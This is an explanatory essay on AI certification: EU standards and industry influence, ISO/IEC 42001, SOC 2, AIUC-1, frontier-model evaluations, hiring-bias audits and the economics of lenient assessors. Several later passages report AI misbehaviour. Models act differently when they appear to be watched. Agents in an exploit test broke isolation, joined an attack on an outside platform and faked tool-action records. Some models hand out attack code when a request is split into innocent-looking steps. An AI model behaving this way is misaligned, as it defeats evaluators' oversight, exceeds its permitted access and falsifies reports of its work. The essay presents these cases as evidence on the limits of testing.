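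Other groups have some influence too. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and civil-society participants told the campaigners that they were improving the drafts.

### What the wording shows

Companies with a majority on a committee have a chance to write rules that suit them. To show capture, critics would also need to find clauses that serve companies at the public's expense, and preferably a record of who proposed them.

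A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. According to an expert who sat on the committee, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it as the quality-management standard under the AI Act. But "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The same expert said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. Suppose a company finds that its software unfairly rejects older applicants. Under the Act, the risk is the harm to those applicants, but under the ISO definition the company could treat the risk as the chance of a lawsuit or a lost customer, and accept it if fixing the software would cost more.

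This wording favours companies, but the AI committee may have inherited it without anyone lobbying for it. ISO uses a common template for its management-system standards, including those on quality and information security, and the template defines risk by its effect on an organisation's aims. The expert recalled that nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until the European work began, which is consistent with either lobbying or inheritance.

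The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the EU AI Act's quality-management duty, and the European standards committee JTC 21 went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and replacing the rest. The consumer group ANEC contributed to the resulting standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Companies did not get the text they wanted, despite their numbers.

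EN 18286 is also a weak test of capture because lawmakers chose its focus when they required a quality-management system in the Act. The standard regulates how a company organises its work and sets no limit on how often a system may fail. Standards on data, bias and accuracy will be a better test, because their drafters can either set measurable limits or tell companies to consider the issue and record the result. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of technical detail. Its checklist calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources. Clauses that still lacked these after the final review would strengthen the case that capture had occurred.

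Outsiders cannot easily trace a weak clause to the company that wanted it, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part. Researchers therefore cannot compare successive drafts with the comments behind them to test whether companies have captured the committees. The evidence so far supports the claim that influence is unequal, and it includes one clear case in which a public authority rejected unsuitable international wording.

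### What developers, certifiers and standards bodies gain

Developers often prefer duties about process to limits on performance. A process duty might require Larkfield to examine its data for bias, act on any it finds and keep a record. A performance limit might forbid it to sell software that wrongly rejects qualified women more than 1% more often than qualified men. Larkfield can be sure of meeting the process duty if it does the work, but it could spend heavily and still miss the performance limit. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants favour best practice over enforceable requirements, and that a focus on process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

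Committees also have legitimate reasons to prefer process requirements to numerical limits on bias. A general standard has to cover both hiring and medical diagnosis, and a limit that suits one may not suit the other. Choosing a limit also means deciding how much unfairness the law should tolerate. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubted that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. But if neither the committee nor lawmakers set a limit, the company decides for itself how much bias is acceptable.

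Certifiers gain from requirements that somebody has to audit. A standard written as advice brings them little work, while a list of duties that a company either meets or doesn't can support a certificate and yearly visits. Several people on JTC 21 work for firms that could profit this way, including the testing company DEKRA and the consultancies Deloitte and Ernst & Young. On its catalogue page for the cybersecurity draft, iTeh Standards already invites customers to contact certifiers, including BSI and Bureau Veritas, months before anyone can comply with the final text.

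Under European law, a complete set of standards can take work away from certifiers. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option if it also follows harmonised standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for the system. Certifiers would gain more from voluntary certificates, which customers may demand from companies that the law allows to check themselves. The Center for European Policy Analysis expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, for its commercial value, and the European standards, for their legal effect. It warns that small suppliers may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors.

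Standards bodies sell more copies of a standard when many companies need it, particularly when the law makes it hard to avoid. Experts who contribute to European standards assign the rights to exploit the text to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies. A strict standard may sell as well as a lax one if companies have to comply with it, but strict requirements may put buyers off when compliance is voluntary.

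BSI, Britain's national standards body, runs the British mirror committee and votes at ISO and, despite Brexit, at CEN. It also sells the published standards and certification to them. In January 2026 it became the first body that UKAS accredited to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. When many companies want to be certified to a standard, BSI earns money from both the text and the audits.

BSI cannot write a standard by itself, because it is one national member among many and its experts come from outside organisations. Its double role can also be useful, because its auditors learn which clauses companies misunderstand and can tell the drafters. But a committee hosted by BSI has to make decisions that affect BSI's certification business, such as whether a new document should contain requirements that companies can be certified against or only guidance.

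### Free access to the text

The sale of standards became a legal problem after the EU Court of Justice ruled in James Elliott Construction (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four such standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies.

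On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the European Commission had to disclose the requested harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in their disclosure because they have legal effects. It did not settle whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard.

The standards bodies still sell their standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for EN 18286, offers the document for sale. However, the Commission reads the judgment as requiring it to disclose a standard on request once the reference appears in the Official Journal, and the reference for EN 18286 has now appeared there. Free copies could reduce the standards bodies' sales of the standards that companies most need.

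The Commission does not extend the right of access to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It told the Ombudsman that these have no legal effect and that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their knowledge. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers such documents.

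Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards is meaningful, but suggested ways to press the standards bodies for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, two British academics, Yeung and Shaw, would go further and have the Commission itself take charge of politically contested standards through "common specifications". The AI Act allows this, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do it unless the committee's standards proved inadequate.

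### Choosing a lenient judge

Companies can also look for a friendlier committee or certifier. Lerner and Tirole (2006) modelled this choice mathematically in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. A working-paper version, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, describes it as a game in three stages. First, the owner of a product or idea (the sponsor) chooses a certifier, knowing that some care more about sponsors and others more about users. The certifier then examines it and decides whether to endorse it. Finally, users decide whether to adopt it. The sponsor wants the most sympathetic certifier whose endorsement will still persuade users.

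In a simplified version with invented numbers, the hidden quality of hiring software is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and the bank loses the equivalent of 2 points by switching to new software. The bank therefore gains only if quality is above 2. A certifier that cared only about the bank would approve products above that mark, or 40% of them.

Larkfield prefers a certifier with a lower pass mark, *t*. The average quality of the products that pass is (*t* + 10)/2, and the bank will buy a certified product if this average is at least 2. The lowest pass mark at which the bank will still buy is therefore −6. Larkfield should choose a certifier with that mark, which approves 80% of products. On average the bank breaks even, but half of the certified products leave it worse off than if it had bought nothing.

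If the bank's switching cost rises to 6 points, Larkfield needs a stricter certifier. The average then has to reach 6, so the lowest workable pass mark rises to 2 and only 40% of products pass. A seller can use a lenient certifier if its product already looks attractive, but if customers are doubtful, it has to accept a tougher examination or improve its offer.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the model against the rules of real standard-setting organisations. As the model predicts, organisations more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. Better standards also tended to go to friendlier organisations. A sponsor's choice of a lenient organisation therefore does not always indicate a poor product, since the sponsor may have had less need of a strict one. These correlations come from technology standards and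 do not measure how AI assessors behave.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 resembles the model. Large companies favoured a text from the international committee, where industry is more dominant. The legal benefit depended on the Commission accepting the text, but the Commission found it inadequate. Corporate customers have been easier to persuade. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA.

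In the example, Larkfield avoids certifiers that approve everything only because the bank knows each certifier's pass mark. Real buyers often know much less, since a strict assessor and a lenient one can issue certificates to the same standard.

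## What assessors examine and what a certificate says

Certificates to different standards can look equally reassuring to a buyer even when the assessors examined different things. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor studies how a company manages its AI work. An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report studies how a company protects data and keeps its services running. AIUC-1 assessors test a particular agent, and evaluators of a frontier model measure what that model can do.

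### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

Before the audit, Larkfield has to set up an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to control its AI work. It has to assess its AI risks, choose controls to deal with them and explain its choices. It also has to carry out at least one internal audit and one management review.

LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a British certifier's guide for its clients, describes the two stages that follow. Stage 1, the document review, usually takes two days. The auditor also interviews senior managers, checks that the chosen controls fit the risks and plans the second stage. In stage 2, auditors check whether staff follow the procedures by interviewing them, watching them work and collecting records. This typically takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from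 Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. If Larkfield's procedure requires staff to answer every applicant's complaint within ten days, an auditor might pick fifteen complaints and compare the date of each with the date of its answer.

LRQA grades the problems it finds as major or minor nonconformities. A major nonconformity means that part of the system is missing or has failed, or that LRQA seriously doubts the company can meet its own policy or the law. LRQA then delays the certificate until it has done a follow-up audit. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet done significant damage, and a company can still get its certificate if it proposes a correction. The bank that buys Larkfield's software may never hear of such weaknesses, because LRQA keeps its reports confidential unless the client agrees to share them or the accreditor requires them.

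Surveillance visits follow the initial audit. LRQA normally makes one every six months, while the Cloud Security Alliance describes yearly visits that take a third as long as the initial audit. Auditors concentrate on a few themes, such as incidents and corrective actions. If they find a major nonconformity, LRQA arranges a special visit, normally within three months, as the first step towards suspending or withdrawing the certificate. LRQA also reminds clients that auditors work from samples and may miss problems in areas where they reported none.

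At the end, LRQA certifies that the management system meets the standard for a stated range of activities. It makes no claim about how accurately or fairly Larkfield's software ranks applicants.

### SOC 2: how a company protects data and services

In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses controls in up to five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every examination covers security, and the client decides which of the others to add. The client also writes the description of its system that the accountant examines.

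A type I report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Suppose Larkfield promises to cancel a departing employee's access within one day. For a type I report, the accountant can read the procedure and check that the system is set up to follow it. For a type II report, she would also sample the people who left during the period and check when each lost access. A type II report lists the tests and any exceptions, so a bank learns much more from it than from a one-page certificate.

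Neither type was designed for AI agents. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 leaves out risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In October 2026, the accountants' institute AICPA proposed an update that would add points on prompt manipulation, corrupted training data, the monitoring of models and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants could adopt them earlier. Until then, a company can receive a clean SOC 2 report even if no one has tested whether its AI can be tricked.

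### AIUC-1: how a particular agent behaves

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. They appear with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

BSI now also offers the audit of policies and controls. Among other things, the auditor checks that the client has named someone to approve changes to the agent, limited the tools the agent can use, and planned what to do if the agent invents facts that cost a customer money.

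AIUC's quarterly technical tests check for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. In AIUC's example, the tester tries to get an agent that handles refunds to issue a refund it has no authority to give, then records the pass criterion, the result, any repair and the retest.

Some requirements do not depend on AIUC's tests. For misuse in cyberattacks or involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the main evidence in the standard is test results from the developer of the underlying model. If Larkfield builds an agent on another company's model, its certificate therefore relies partly on that company's tests of its own product. This may matter little for a hiring agent, but a buyer could easily assume that AIUC had done the tests itself.

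AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shows conformity with specified criteria and does not guarantee safety. It also advised banks to assess each agent as they have set it up, with their own data, tools and permissions. That advice fits AIUC's commercial interest, which it disclosed, but it limits what AIUC can claim for its certificate.

### Outside evaluations of frontier models

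Evaluators of a frontier model depend on the access its developer gives them. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send questions to the model and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few had early access or could see internal documents. Evaluators mostly measured what models could do and, increasingly, how models tended to behave, such as whether they deceived users. They rarely examined how the developer made decisions or protected its systems.

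Evaluators might measure a dangerous capability by giving a model forty pieces of flawed software and counting how many it can break into. They may also try to get round its safeguards, an exercise called red-teaming. A typical careful conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

The public may see only part of such a report. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often left out methods, and sometimes the evaluators' names, when they described outside tests. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators be free to publish their findings. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law,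 told Krywko that such redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff, and that the audit team needs someone qualified to examine each role in the development team.

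### A certified company with a dangerous model

A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate honestly and still sell a model that fails a dangerous-capability test. Suppose a company builds a general-purpose assistant. Its managers identify help with cyberattacks as a risk and require the assistant to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in an internal test. It refuses 485 of the 500 requests staff send, or 97%, so the managers approve the release and file the results. The certifier later interviews the staff, inspects the file, confirms that everyone followed the procedure and issues the certificate.

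An outside evaluator then spends three weeks on the same assistant. She asks for each attack in small, innocent-looking steps rather than outright. The assistant produces working attack code for 12 of 40 target programs, which is above her limit of 4, so it fails.

Nobody has broken a rule. The standard sets no maximum for attack code, Calder tested the model as it had promised, and the certifier's job was to judge the management system. Calder can keep its certificate if it records the new finding and deals with it under its procedures. It might then repair the model, but the procedures might also allow senior managers to accept the risk.

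The result could have been different if Calder's policy had promised never to release a model that could write working attack code. LRQA's definition of a major nonconformity includes serious doubt about whether a company can achieve its own policy, so a certifier might have grounds to act. A certifier is therefore less likely to act against a company with a vague policy than against one that makes a precise promise.

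The management system may still speed up the repair, because it gives Calder someone responsible for the problem, a record of what the company tested and a procedure for correcting mistakes. But a buyer who wants to know whether the assistant can write attack code needs the evaluator's report.

### How the scope of a certificate shrinks

The client has considerable power over which product an assessor examines. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the client decides which of its products counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. If Larkfield sells one agent that answers applicants' questions and another that rejects applicants, it could have only the first certified and advertise itself as a certified company.

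Frontier developers have many more products to choose from, including research models, trial versions, versions made for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about the best-behaved system can mislead people about the rest. A developer may also secure its public product but poorly guard its model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public product's safeguards.

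A product built from safe parts is not necessarily safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but carry it out when an agent splits the task into many steps. Conversely, strong filters can make a risky model fairly safe to use. An assessor who tests only the model could therefore judge the product too leniently or too harshly.

Dates narrow the scope further. Suppose Larkfield passes its ISO/IEC 42001 audit and its AIUC-1 tests on 1 March, and its latest type II SOC 2 report covers the year to the end of February. On 1 April, Larkfield replaces the model inside its agent. A bank that reads all three documents in mid-May could find each one accurate, even though no outside assessor has examined the new model.

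Each scheme deals with the change in its own way:

- An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can look at how Larkfield managed the change at the next visit, which on LRQA's usual schedule would be in September. LRQA expects clients to report significant changes to the scope of the certificate, and its example is a change in the number of staff.
- The SOC 2 report still describes the past year correctly. The accountant will come to the new model in the next report, if it affects the controls in scope.
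- Under AIUC-1, Larkfield has to test the new model itself and have a named person approve it. The next round of outside tests is due by 1 June.

AIUC-1 reacts fastest, but as Zeltser points out, the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a new model, new instructions, new tools or wider permissions should prompt a reassessment of whatever the change affects.

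Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and examine new releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would monitor the settings and behaviour that change from day to day.

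### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can also differ in how much the auditors relied on the developer's word. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show this difference.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors can detect | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
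| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; incident and decision records; interviews across the company | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results; staff ignoring policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training of models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, the training data and all relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
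| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples of this level in AI. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves.

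AAL-3 auditors could examine any part of the company, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. It is meant to convince even a reader, such as a rival government, who assumes the company will cheat whenever it can.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They tentatively dated the two highest levels to early and late 2027, also depending on investment. The price rises with the level, from a few hundred thousand dollars for an AAL-1 audit to several million a year at the highest level.

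A high level means readers can be more confident in the auditors' conclusion, whatever it is. Auditors could complete an AAL-3 audit and conclude that a developer's safeguards were poor. If a developer advertises "AAL-3" without the findings, customers might mistake a measure of the audit's thoroughness for a safety grade.

### What tests of frontier models can't establish

Even a large test can miss rare failures. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 attempts to get a model to help with an attack, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 0.3%, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. If people make a million similar attempts, as many as 3,000 could succeed without contradicting the test.

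This calculation assumes that real attackers try the same kinds of things as the evaluators, and that the model behaves the same way for both. The second assumption is now in doubt. According to Krywko, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models adapt to the user's apparent identity. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length.

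Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this no longer happens with newer models, and that the field has no known solution to the problem. AIUC also warned the Financial Stability Board that written reasoning may not match the steps a model took, and recommended relying on records of the model's actions.

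Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of detecting observation. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help people anticipate new problems. Sampling shows how a model behaves in normal use but may miss rare dangers. Staged tests can look for those dangers, but the model may detect that it is being tested.

Agents can also interfere with the test itself. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. *Certified Uncertain*, Depp's essay for a conservative American legal advocacy group, summarises the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Roughly 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for AI developers. The investigators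 found faked records of actions by software tools in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but they had no direct access to the main model involved. They had to rely on other, sometimes unreliable, AI agents to read much of the material. The main model was an internal research system, so the episode does not show how often commercial products do this. It does mean evaluators of capable agents have to check test records for tampering before they can trust the score.

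Evaluators also lack an agreed pass mark. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wrote that testers can learn a lot about a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Without a common threshold, auditors have to judge a developer partly against its own policies. A model that solves 15% of a set of attack tasks would pass at a developer whose limit is 20% and fail at one whose limit is 10%.

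An assessor can truthfully report that a named version of a model did not show a particular dangerous capability in a described set of tests. An assessor who certifies the model as "safe" makes a claim about untested uses, attackers and later versions, and no testing method in 2026 could support that claim.

### Is certification premature?

Some critics conclude that certification should wait or that governments should not require it. Depp accepts that tests find real problems, and cites the OpenAI incident as an example, but he objects to making a test result a condition of release. He argues that knowledge about safety comes largely from use, and that officials can only require the best methods already known. He also fears that companies would use a government certificate in their advertising and that jurors would mistake it for a guarantee.

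Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology raised a more basic objection in AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He argued that harm usually arises from the way people and other systems use a model, so nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe apart from its use. He also argued that certification would help companies keep their products secret. The first argument is strong against certifying a model for every use, but weaker against certifying that one bank's refund agent stays within its spending limit.

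Hadfield agrees that the science is immature but still favors outside verification, because the alternative, she argues, is to let developers grade their own work. She expects a paid market for verifiers to attract the people and money needed to develop better tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The testing improved those models, although nobody could certify them as safe.

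Partial checks have some value, because a buyer who learns that a model passed one test knows more than before. The disagreement is mostly about how people will interpret the results. A buyer who takes a pass as proof of general safety and drops her own precautions may end up worse off than with no certificate.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required one narrow kind of AI audit since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. The law covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

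The auditor's main task is to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a bank using Larkfield's software selects 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 240 of 800 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

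Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. A rule of thumb long used in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, but the bank can publish its 0.75 and keep using the software. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. It also doesn't have to test whether the software picks people who do the job well, and a tool that chose candidates at random would get a ratio close to 1.

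Few employers published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Employers without a report had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not help enough to count, a judgement the law leaves largely to them. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

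In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

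## Why an assessor paid by the client may be lenient

An assessor that finds a serious fault in a client's system can report it and perhaps lose the client, or pass the system and hope that nobody finds out. Defenders of paid certification expect assessors to stay honest to protect their reputations, and economists have worked out the conditions under which this should happen.

### When a reputation is worth protecting

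An assessor that passes a bad system gains immediately, for example by keeping a client that would otherwise leave. If someone later exposes the false certificate, buyers stop trusting the assessor and it loses its future profits. The assessor therefore benefits from passing a bad system only if the immediate gain exceeds the value of those future profits multiplied by the chance of exposure.

Call the gain *b*, the chance of exposure *q* and the yearly profit of an honest assessor *π*. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. Honesty then pays if

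*b* ≤ *q* × *δπ*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose an assessor earns $1 million a year and *δ* is 0.9, so that next year's dollar is worth 90 cents today and the following year's 81 cents. Its profits from next year onwards are worth $9 million today. If passing a bad client would bring in $500,000, the assessor should stay honest as long as the chance of exposure is at least 0.5/9, or about 5.6%.

Now suppose price competition cuts its yearly profit to $100,000. The temptation is the same as before, but the assessor's future profits are worth only $900,000, so it has much less to lose. The chance of exposure has to be about 56% to keep it honest.

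An assessor can gain from leniency without taking a bribe, by keeping the client's fees. A client that brings in $50,000 of profit every year, starting now, is worth $500,000 at the same discount factor. If the assessor fears only the loss of such fees, a general fall in prices reduces both the temptation and the future profits, so competition does little harm. Competition is more dangerous when the gain doesn't depend on audit prices. For example, a side payment could reflect what the certificate is worth to the client. Larkfield would earn $480,000 a year from its contract with the bank, so it could afford to offer a lot for a pass.

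The formula also assumes that a reputation for accuracy is good for business. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* shows that this assumption can stop holding for a certifier with no competitors. Greater accuracy attracts sellers of good products but sometimes drives away sellers of weak ones, who also pay fees. Past a certain point, the certifier may earn more by becoming less accurate.

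### High prices and few assessors

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models this choice in full. In each period, a new producer arrives with one product of hidden quality. The certifier can inspect the product for a fee and announce the truth, or offer to announce top quality in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the real quality once they use the product, and they never again believe a certifier that lied. Because buyers always discover a lie, the paper's condition for honesty matches the formula above with *q* set to 1.

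He found that honest certification requires high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose. When certificates cost more, fewer producers buy them, so some fairly good products stay uncertified and raise the average price of uncertified products. The maker of a bad product therefore has less to gain from a false certificate and offers a smaller bribe.

This last effect can be tiny. In the simplest version of the model, inspection costs nothing and the certifier receives the whole bribe. At the monopolist's preferred price, which is 25% of the value of the best product, the certifier stays honest only if its discount factor is at least 0.857. Raising the price to 29% lowers that minimum only to 0.854. It matters much more that the certifier earns a healthy profit at all.

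Strausz also found that honesty is easier to sustain when one certifier serves the whole market. If ten assessors split $1 million of yearly profit equally, each has only $100,000 a year to protect, but a client can still offer any one of them as large a bribe as it would offer a sole assessor. The same reasoning explains why producers hire outsiders instead of vouching for themselves. A producer has only its own future sales to protect, while a certifier has income from many producers to protect and, in the model, can cheat for only one at a time.

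These findings conflict with a common argument for licensed private AI assessors. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters expect competition to discipline the assessors and improve technical standards. Competition may well improve their methods, but it also reduces what each assessor would lose by cheating.

Relying on a single assessor also has a weakness, because buyers who catch it lying cannot switch to another. Strausz assumes that they abandon it anyway, but a government that had made the assessor's certificate a condition of sale might find it difficult to do so.

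Strausz thought that certifiers generally resist capture and that documented cases of capture were relatively rare. This supports the reputation argument, although documented cases exclude any that nobody discovered.

### How little a truthful certificate can reveal

A certifier can tell buyers very little without lying. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that chooses what to disclose. In a range of settings, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

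Suppose, for example, that the hidden value of hiring software is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10,000, so the average is $5,000. A certifier charges $4,900 to certify only that the software is worth more than nothing. If buyers take the lack of a certificate as a sign of failure and assume that uncertified software is worthless, every seller pays. Certified software then sells for $5,000, of which the certifier keeps $4,900, and buyers know no more than before. Buyers put sellers under similar pressure when their purchasing checklists record only whether a supplier holds a certificate.

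Competition helps with this problem, since Lizzeri found that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. This can make truthful certificates more informative, but competition also increases the temptation to issue false ones.

Ordinary product labels show a similar pattern. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, notes that certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which the law requires on large appliances, gives the actual energy use and expected running cost.

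There can also be a legitimate reason to issue a pass without a grade. The economists Pollrich and Wagner argue that less precise certificates reduce the threat of capture because they limit the bribes a certifier can obtain. If certificates carry no grades, a bad producer can buy only a pass, which is worth less to it than a top grade.

### Shopping among honest assessors

Even if every assessor is honest, a client can get a misleading certificate by trying several assessors and publishing only the result it likes.

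Suppose Larkfield's system is unsafe, and each assessor wrongly passes 20% of unsafe systems through ordinary error. If Larkfield tries four assessors whose errors are independent, the chance that all four catch the problem is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Larkfield therefore has about a 59% chance of getting at least one pass to show the bank.

The bank therefore learns less from any certificate. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and assessors also wrongly fail 20% of the safe ones. If every client gets one attempt, 80% of certified systems are safe. If every client gets four, almost all the safe systems pass, but so do 59% of the unsafe ones, and only 63% of certified systems are safe. This also hurts a careful company that passed at the first attempt, because the bank can't distinguish it from one that failed three times before passing.

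The calculation assumes that the assessors make different mistakes. If all four ran the same test and missed the same fault, Larkfield would gain nothing from three extra attempts. Different methods would help the bank if it saw all four results, but they help Larkfield if the bank sees only one.

Shopping also takes time and money, unless the client pays only for results it wants to use. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have typically been paid this way. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that examines an investment and shows its proposed rating to the issuer, the company selling the investment. The issuer then decides whether to pay for publication. The model includes sophisticated investors, who understand the conflict of interest, and trusting investors, who simply believe the ratings.

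An agency in this model inflates its ratings when the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation, the same comparison as in the formula above. Even when agencies are truthful, two serve investors worse than one, because an issuer that receives one good report and one bad report publishes only the good one, and trusting investors then buy too much. With the 20% error rate from the Larkfield example, a second honest agency would raise a bad investment's chance of getting at least one good rating from 20% to 36%.

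Bolton and colleagues also found that two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, so the result doesn't justify monopoly in general. Shopping for ratings is profitable only if enough investors are trusting, since the others can treat a missing rating as bad news.

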